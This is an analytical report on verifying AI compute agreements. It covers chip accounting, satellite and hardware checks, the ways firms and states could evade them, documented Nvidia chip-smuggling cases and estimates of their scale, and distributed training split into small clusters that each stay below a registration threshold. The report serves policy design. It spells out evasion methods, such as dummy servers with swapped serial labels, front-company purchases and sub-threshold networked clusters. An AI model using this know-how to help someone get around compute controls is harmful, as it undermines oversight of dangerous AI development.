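# State and private evaders in the design of compute verification

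## What compute verification checks and who might evade it

Compute verification means checking from outside that AI chips are where their owners declare them to be and are used only in agreed ways. Compute is processing power, which analysts count in chips or in the operations the chips carry out. A regulator may want to check companies in its own country, and a government may want to check a rival government before agreeing to hold back its own AI projects. Domestic rules and American export controls on chips already exist. International schemes were still proposals or early talks in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the field.

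Companies and governments have different ways to cheat, because a company has to buy its chips from someone and avoid the police, while a government may own the chip factory and command the police.

### Chips and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Chips are commonly compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, or about 10^15 FLOP a second, according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet.

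Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. The *AI Chip Owners* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H100 chip about 40,000 years. A single chip also has too little memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, enough to fill thirteen chips. Developers therefore split the job across thousands of connected chips.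 By Epoch AI's count, the largest single data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026.

Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. For this reason, most verification proposals focus on training.

How long a given number of chips needs for a given run is simple arithmetic. Chips never sustain their rated speed, because they wait for data and for one another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 40% as an illustrative utilisation for training and note that firms rarely publish the real number. Training compute is then:

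number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × running time in seconds

A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and takes about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and takes about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
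| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times, since the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second in that format, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But the estimates assume one well-connected cluster, and an evader who scatters chips over many places loses some speed. Training for longer is a poor substitute for more chips. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months, so 290 days is already slightly longer than a commercial developer would choose.

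### What a rule on compute limits

The simplest rule caps the operations used in one training run. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips would need five years to reach the threshold for a ban, but only 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring.

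Other drafts set the ban at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Two of them also cap a cluster's speed at 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. The proposals' FLOP thresholds thus differ by up to a factor of 1,000. An evader with 1,000 hidden H100s would exceed the lowest threshold within a month but would need more than a lifetime to exceed the highest.

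Rules can also concern what developers do with the chips. A government might require them to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that inspectors face much the same problem with all such rules, because they have to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips.

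Regulators focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a file of weights, whereas chips are expensive and specialised, come from a handful of factories, and use a lot of electricity. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, so a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models every year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of a threefold gain each year, at which a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

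### Three tasks

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that wherever there is enough compute to break an agreement, somebody must have it under control. They derive three tasks from this principle, building on a similar division by Scher and colleagues.

The first task is to prevent any monitored facility from using its chips in ways that break the rules. The second is to ensure that every relevant new chip that leaves a factory ends up in a monitored facility. The third is to find existing undeclared chips.

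Koopmanschap and Barten judge the first two tasks achievable with known means, partly because each has a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production at the few plants that make them. The third task has no such fallback, because inspectors cannot shut down a site they have not found.

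The second and third tasks are linked, because hidden compute can come only from chips that existed when the agreement began or from chips that leaked out afterwards. If no chips leak, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for it has to succeed only once, at the start. This reasoning fits Barnett's assessment that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold and scattered.

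The argument is sound but depends on two conditions. The first is that the threshold stays where it is. If better algorithms force negotiators to lower it, clusters that were once too small to matter begin to matter, and the search has to start again. The second is that governments control their own factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assume this and don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Barnett warns that states also have an incentive to cheat early, by stockpiling chips before an expected ban takes effect.

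### Four layers of checking

The means of carrying out these tasks fall into four verification layers, each an independent kind of check.

**Chip accounting** follows AI chips from the factory to the buyer to the site, and looks for any that are missing. It draws on factory inspections, customs data, bank reports of large purchases and registries of chip locations. It is practical because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines for the finest circuits. Chips that have already been sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners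 Explorer* cites one estimate that over 100,000 were smuggled into China in 2024.

**Hardware mechanisms** are features on or around a chip that report or restrict where it is or what it does. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. This proof holds only while the key inside the chip stays secret. Other designs count operations on the chip, or attach a separate device that records its power use or the data it exchanges with its neighbours. Ansari compared 20 hardware-level measures and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. The party under suspicion has physical possession of all these mechanisms and may attack them by methods ranging from altering software to working on the silicon in a laboratory.

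**Site detection** means finding the building that houses the chips. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and waste heat, and electricity records can reveal a large, constant load. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes these methods as national technical means, which one state can use on another without permission. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to become unreliable below about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw.

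**Human sources** are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. They need no new technology and can help with any of the three tasks. How well they work depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are, which nobody can measure in advance.

Baker and colleagues use "layer" more strictly, to mean a set of checks that could verify compliance by itself. They count six: one on the chip, two in devices beside it and three that rely on people. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, which is reasonable because neither these images nor purchase records can show what a chip is computing. The four broad layers overlap, but none can simply replace another.

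### Who might evade the checks

Most work on compute verification designs for a single kind of opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state, and say that AI companies are generally less capable and more likely to have whistleblowers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a well-funded developer that keeps each of its clusters below the reporting threshold. Ansari distinguishes commercial, non-state and state attackers, but only by what they can do to hardware. Money, law and geography matter as much, and states that import their chips differ from states that make them.

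| Ability | Firm | Criminal group | Chip-importing state | Chip-making state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | Openly, or through shell companies | Through brokers and front companies | Openly until a ban; can stockpile beforehand | As an importer, and from its own industry |
| Manufacture chips | No | No | No | Yes, perhaps slower ones |
| Open up hardware | Mostly software attacks | Laboratory tools on selected chips, if well funded | Advanced laboratories, if it has them; one chip at a time | Advanced laboratories, plus hidden flaws added at the factory |
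| Refuse inspectors | Not for long where courts work | Only by hiding or choosing a lax country | Yes, at the risk of losing its chip supply | Yes, with less to lose |
| Silence staff | Contracts and dismissal | Threats and small numbers | Secrecy laws, prison, surveillance | Secrecy laws, prison, surveillance |
| Supply power unnoticed | Small sites only | Small sites only | Military sites and control of grid records | Military sites and control of grid records |

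These are typical cases, and an actual evader may have traits from more than one column. A firm backed by a friendly government gains much of what a state has. A poor state without a chip laboratory may be worse at opening hardware than a rich company.

The ability to refuse inspectors most clearly separates states from everyone else. But Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count against the party that refuses. Refusal is weaker evidence of cheating with AI chips, because governments may have large numbers of them in military data centres and legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out, such as protecting ordinary secrets.

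Access to electricity gives states only a limited advantage over private evaders, because a cluster can run on a modest amount. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could hide a cluster of that size, and conclude that verifiers should put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for data centres.

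### The binding layer

The binding layer is the one that limits how much compute a given evader can hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm could obtain 2,000 H100s before chip accounting revealed the gap, staff a site of 5,000 before somebody talked, and build a site of up to 10,000 without satellites detecting it. Chip accounting is the binding layer because it limits the firm to 2,000 hidden chips. Making the satellites twice as sensitive would not lower that limit.

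A hypothetical state with its own chip factory could divert 50,000 chips from the records and keep the staff of a 30,000-chip site quiet, but it could hide only 10,000 chips at one site from the same satellites. Site detection is therefore the limiting check. Stricter purchase records would not reduce the number it could hide there until they brought the number of diverted chips below 10,000.

In practice, each layer of verification has some chance of detecting a violation, and that chance rises with the size of the violation. An evader can also choose between routes, such as misusing declared chips or building a covert site. Baker and colleagues reason that an evader who wants to avoid being caught will take the route with the lowest chance of detection, so that route determines the strength of the whole system. They add that small violations along several routes can add up. Along any one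 route, however, the evader has to get past every layer that covers it, so the strictest of those layers matters most.

Whether the resulting limit is good enough depends on the rule's compute threshold. The firm's 2,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days and 10^27 in about 40 years. The state's 10,000 would reach the same thresholds in 29 days and eight years, respectively.

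## Chip smugglers and the purchase records that exposed some of them

The best evidence on private evaders comes from prosecutors' detailed accounts of some of the methods used to smuggle Nvidia chips into China. The smugglers break American export law rather than an agreement on AI, but a firm that wanted a hidden cluster would start the same way, by buying chips under a false name or lying about what they were for.

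The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Chinese companies may generally still rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Selling the chips is also legal in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a smuggler has to avoid detection only until the chips cross the border.

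Sellers have to find out who will use the chips, and their compliance staff can put an order on hold or audit the customer's premises. The Commerce Department can send an officer abroad for an end-use check, which verifies that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. It can also subpoena records, fine companies and blacklist foreign firms. Kurland (2024), speaking for the department's enforcement staff, told the Senate that no other country had as large a set of enforcement tools. But Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so its sales records often don't identify the final user.

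### The Supermicro servers

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Department of Justice press release on the indictment, gives the prosecutors' account. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

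According to the prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a firm in Southeast Asia, known in the case only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The group prepared false documents so that Supermicro's staff would approve the orders. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

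Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It doesn't give a figure for how much of the rest went there, but it also alleges in the indictment that Company-1 had no room for so many servers and that most of them went to China.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equal in computing power to 141,000 H100s, if half of them were B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia model. At the same mix, the chips shipped in those few weeks in spring 2025 would equal about 29,000 H100s. In one cluster, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in ten days.

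Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious of the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

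The conspirators allegedly set up thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the servers, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, to show anyone who wanted to see them. They displayed some for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and reused some of those for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

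The trick could work only on an inspector who just compared labels with a list. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed it. Chips that reported their own location would also have made it harder, provided nobody could forge the reports.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027, four months later than first planned (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

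Supermicro itself is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, or that the company had sold restricted products to banned customers. The indictment does not contradict this, since smugglers use front companies precisely because they are not on any blacklist. An internal review of 11 export transactions in 2024 found no sign of evasion, though Gerut notes that the alleged smuggling had already begun.

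### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba, and renting to Alibaba is legal as long as the chips stay outside China. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the same type of chip as the H100. They were worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online.

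Nvidia listed about 86,000 GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips make up more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI, which takes both totals from press reports, estimates that the missing chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

A gap between two lists does not prove smuggling, because the chips may be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere between none and all of the 50,000 went to China. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

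The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police and customs began their own in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of all its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials carried out a joint check, as The Business Times reported in *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

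Most of this became public only in November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to Megaspeed. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive any product covered by American export rules and are normally refused one. By then Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion, which, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, is not a finding that diversion took place.

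Singapore's police have closed one part of their inquiry after finding insufficient evidence that a former director of Megaspeed had made false declarations about server purchases, Koh (2026) reports in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

### Guilty pleas and open charges

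Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips over about seven months, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, which sells servers with Nvidia chips. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard sale within the United States to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. Because the sale was domestic on paper, it didn't require an export licence.

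According to Epoch AI's reading of the plea agreement, 1,776 chips reached China, about a quarter of the planned purchase. The Justice Department says it seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and four companies over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The charges are for fraud and money laundering because Singapore does not enforce American export rules. Prosecutors charged the companies in July 2026, according to Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the fifth person, a company director, received 41 charges over 917 servers on 13 November.

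In autumn 2026 American authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 people charged in six investigations since the Trump administration took office.

| Case | Scale | Position in early December 2026 |
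|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | Sun has pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared in court |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Company and owner have pleaded guilty |
| Singapore server purchases | 917 servers in the latest charges | Charges against five people and four companies |
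| Californian company owner | Over $300 million of servers | Arrest and charges |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation and Entity List; no finding of diversion |

### How much smuggling there was

These cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. Epoch AI estimates the total up to the end of 2025 in two ways, one based on chips leaving legal trade and one based on the market for them inside China.

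The diversion method starts from a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then allows for allegations that are false, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody detected:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI runs this calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, but central values give a fair idea of the result. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, they and the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the number to about 150,000. If only a quarter of smuggling becomes known, the total is about 600,000. Epoch AI's median by this method is 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

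The detection rate has the largest effect, and nobody can observe it directly. Epoch AI estimated it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. The main text of its report gives a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%.

The footnote probably matches the model. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions for some other inputs, such as the number of vendors, and the median of a lognormal is the square root of the product of its lower and upper bounds. Bounds of 10% and 60% give a median of 24.5%, as in the footnote, while 10% and 80% would give 28%. These medians are nearly the same, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate. It matters at the low end, where the rough calculation above gives about 250,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at 60% detection and about 190,000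 at 80%.

The resale method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a vendor. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors for that year. Sales per vendor are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips. If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips and together handled 82% of the trade, the total for 2024 would be about 146,000 chips. Epoch AI's combined estimate for that year is 169,000 chips. For both years together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

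Epoch AI averages the two methods, giving more weight to diversion, for a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of the AI compute in China and about 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are independent, and both of these rely on press investigations and share several cases. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips in the diversion method, and no court has yet established how many chips went to China in either case.

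Other estimates offer limited support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter *ChinaTalk* put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But *ChinaTalk* built on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from the think tank too. It is well established that chips were smuggled on a large scale, but not whether the total was 300,000 H100-equivalents or more than a million.

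### What the records caught, and when

The 25% in Epoch AI's model is the share of smuggling that eventually comes to light, not the share that is intercepted. Detection is easier than interception because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Epoch AI also leaves out attempts known to have failed, so its list cannot show how often enforcement succeeds.

Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement disrupted alleged plans to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s, but these were small next to the shipments that got through. In the Supermicro case, $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China three months before the company's August 2025 audit, seven months before the Commerce inspection, and ten months before the public charges. Epoch AI mentions that Commerce had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 before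 the charges became public.

The longer it takes to cut off a smuggler's supply, the more chips get through. Company-1 bought the equivalent of about 6,000 H100s a month on average over two years. If most went to China, each extra month gave buyers there several thousand more.

Chips also tend to become hard to trace once they cross a border. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that servers from Singapore had gone to Malaysia but that he did not know whether they had stayed there. He had asked Malaysia and the United States for more information (Fortune, 2025). Trade data can sometimes show where chips went next. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, used such data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4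 million, less than 3% of the value of what Company-1 allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

### Missing records or weak enforcement

Purchase records can limit what a private evader hides only if someone has the right record and can act on it in time. In the two largest cases, the records existed. Supermicro's staff could compare Company-1's orders with its data-centre space, and they were suspicious enough to stop shipments. Customs data and Nvidia's list together revealed the gap at Megaspeed.

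The failure in the Supermicro case was in the checking. If the indictment is right, a board member and a senior manager worked against their own compliance staff, and auditors received false leases and saw fake servers. More paperwork would not have helped much, since the conspirators could have forged that too. An auditor who was not chosen by the seller and who tested the machines would have been much harder to fool.

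The Hao Global case is different because a useful record was missing. Lenovo recorded a domestic sale, and nobody had to report where the chips went next. A registry that followed each chip after its first sale would have closed this gap, at least if somebody checked the entries. C4ADS likewise calls for checks on users after the sale.

Governments cooperated poorly in both directions. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs states in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can act only when a smuggler also breaks Singaporean law, for instance by lying to a supplier. When Singapore asked for information about Supermicro in 2025, it received little help. Koh reports that the authorities cited limited information as the reason they lacked evidence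 against Megaspeed's former director.

It is harder to tell how much a shortage of staff contributed. Commerce had the legal powers it needed and opened its investigation in 2024, but it did not ask for Nvidia's sales records on Megaspeed until May 2025. It may have had too few investigators, or it may have moved slowly to avoid alerting a suspect.

The smugglers' greatest advantage was a safe market. Vendors in China advertised restricted chips online, and buyers left ordinary business records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that Chinese tax invoices showed one company, Sharetronic, had obtained about 300 servers with banned chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. The Chinese government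 could have traced the chips through such records, but it had no reason to enforce American law. The main drawback of smuggling was the higher price, as smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges.

Evasion would be harder in a country whose government wanted to catch evaders. Vendors could not advertise, and invoices like Sharetronic's would become evidence against the buyer. The smuggling totals therefore probably overstate what a private evader could obtain under an agreement that China had joined. They also combine the purchases of many customers. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would take more than two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

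Late detection would also do less damage under such an agreement, because the police could still seize the chips, though they could not undo any training already finished. If discovery took ten months, as long as it took for charges to follow the Supermicro shipments of spring 2025, an evader could reach 10^25 FLOP with about 1,000 H100s but would need nearly 100,000 to reach 10^27.

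## A private network of small clusters below a registration limit

Suppose a company wants to train a banned model but cannot hide a data centre. It might put 16 H100s in each of a hundred rented offices and connect the clusters over the internet. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of that size needs no registration.

The drafters chose this limit partly because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. They avoided a lower limit because small clusters are hard to find. They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100.

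The company's network would still be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of the offices would see a legal number of chips, and the company could deny that they were part of a larger cluster.

One such cluster would need about five years to reach the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP. A hundred of them, each performing 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, would need:

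10^24 ÷ (100 × 6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would shorten this to about a week. At their prices, the 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million. Hao Global got a similar number into China, so a private buyer can obtain that many, though the company's owner later pleaded guilty.

### Training over ordinary internet links

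The 18-day figure assumes that the clusters train as efficiently apart as they would together. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The sites normally average their adjustments after every step to keep the copies identical. Data centres have links fast enough for this, but a home connection uploads only about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), one round of averaging for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

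Low-communication training reduces the traffic in two ways. First, the sites exchange updates rarely. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each copy can train alone for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes. Second, the sites compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, described below, each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. The site adds whatever it leaves out to its next update, so small changes are still sent eventually.

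Neither step reduces efficiency much by itself. The larger loss comes from the copies drifting apart between exchanges. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pictures training as a walk downhill towards fewer errors. Two copies may descend parallel valleys, in which case their average lies on the hill between them.

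The loss grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continues, a hundred sites would need about 2.4 times as much compute as a single cluster. In Rahman's model, the factor is nearly four for 101 sites. With these factors, the company's 18 days would become roughly six to ten weeks, which is hardly an obstacle.

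Researchers are also trying to reduce this loss. *SPICE* (November 2026) presents a method in which each site exchanges fewer numbers with more partners, which limits the drop in quality as copies are added.

### How large such runs have been

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. They alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model was trained on about half as much text as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did about as well as Llama 2 70B on some standard tests and somewhat worse on others. The AI research newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*, 2026) judged it respectable for 2023 or 2024 but old-fashioned for 2026.

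Eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under MIRI's draft. Two newer projects used much smaller units by splitting the model so that each participant held only a few of its layers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards, whose owners joined and left throughout the 40-day run. The system reached 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre.

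In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a far larger model on 48 separate A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at about 65% of data-centre speed. His team stopped after two days because of the cost, so the test is good evidence of speed but little evidence of how well a finished model would perform.

| Run | Weights | Participants | Training text (tokens, or word fragments) | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
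| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP |

The last column uses the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token. By this measure, Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, internet runs would need more than five years to catch up, and Epoch AI doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

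However, an evader may not need to catch up. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run, and a twentieth of the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### What the evader would pay

Rahman built a simulator to estimate the cheapest network that could reach each threshold in about two years of training, using clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents connected at 100 megabits per second.

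| Compute reached, after losses from distribution | Clusters | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Developers today train for much less than two years, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake such a long run. Rahman puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months in the current market. But a treaty that slowed progress would keep a slow run worthwhile for longer.

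The last column also accounts for a second loss. Small clusters have too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one that makes poor use of additional data. Going from 34 clusters to 4,706 costs over 120 times as much but raises the model's effective compute only about threefold. An evader can therefore break a low threshold cheaply with small clusters, but approaching the frontier with them is very expensive.

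The estimates also become less reliable towards the bottom of the table, because Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. A network of two clusters is well within that range, but one with thousands is far outside it.

### A limit on memory

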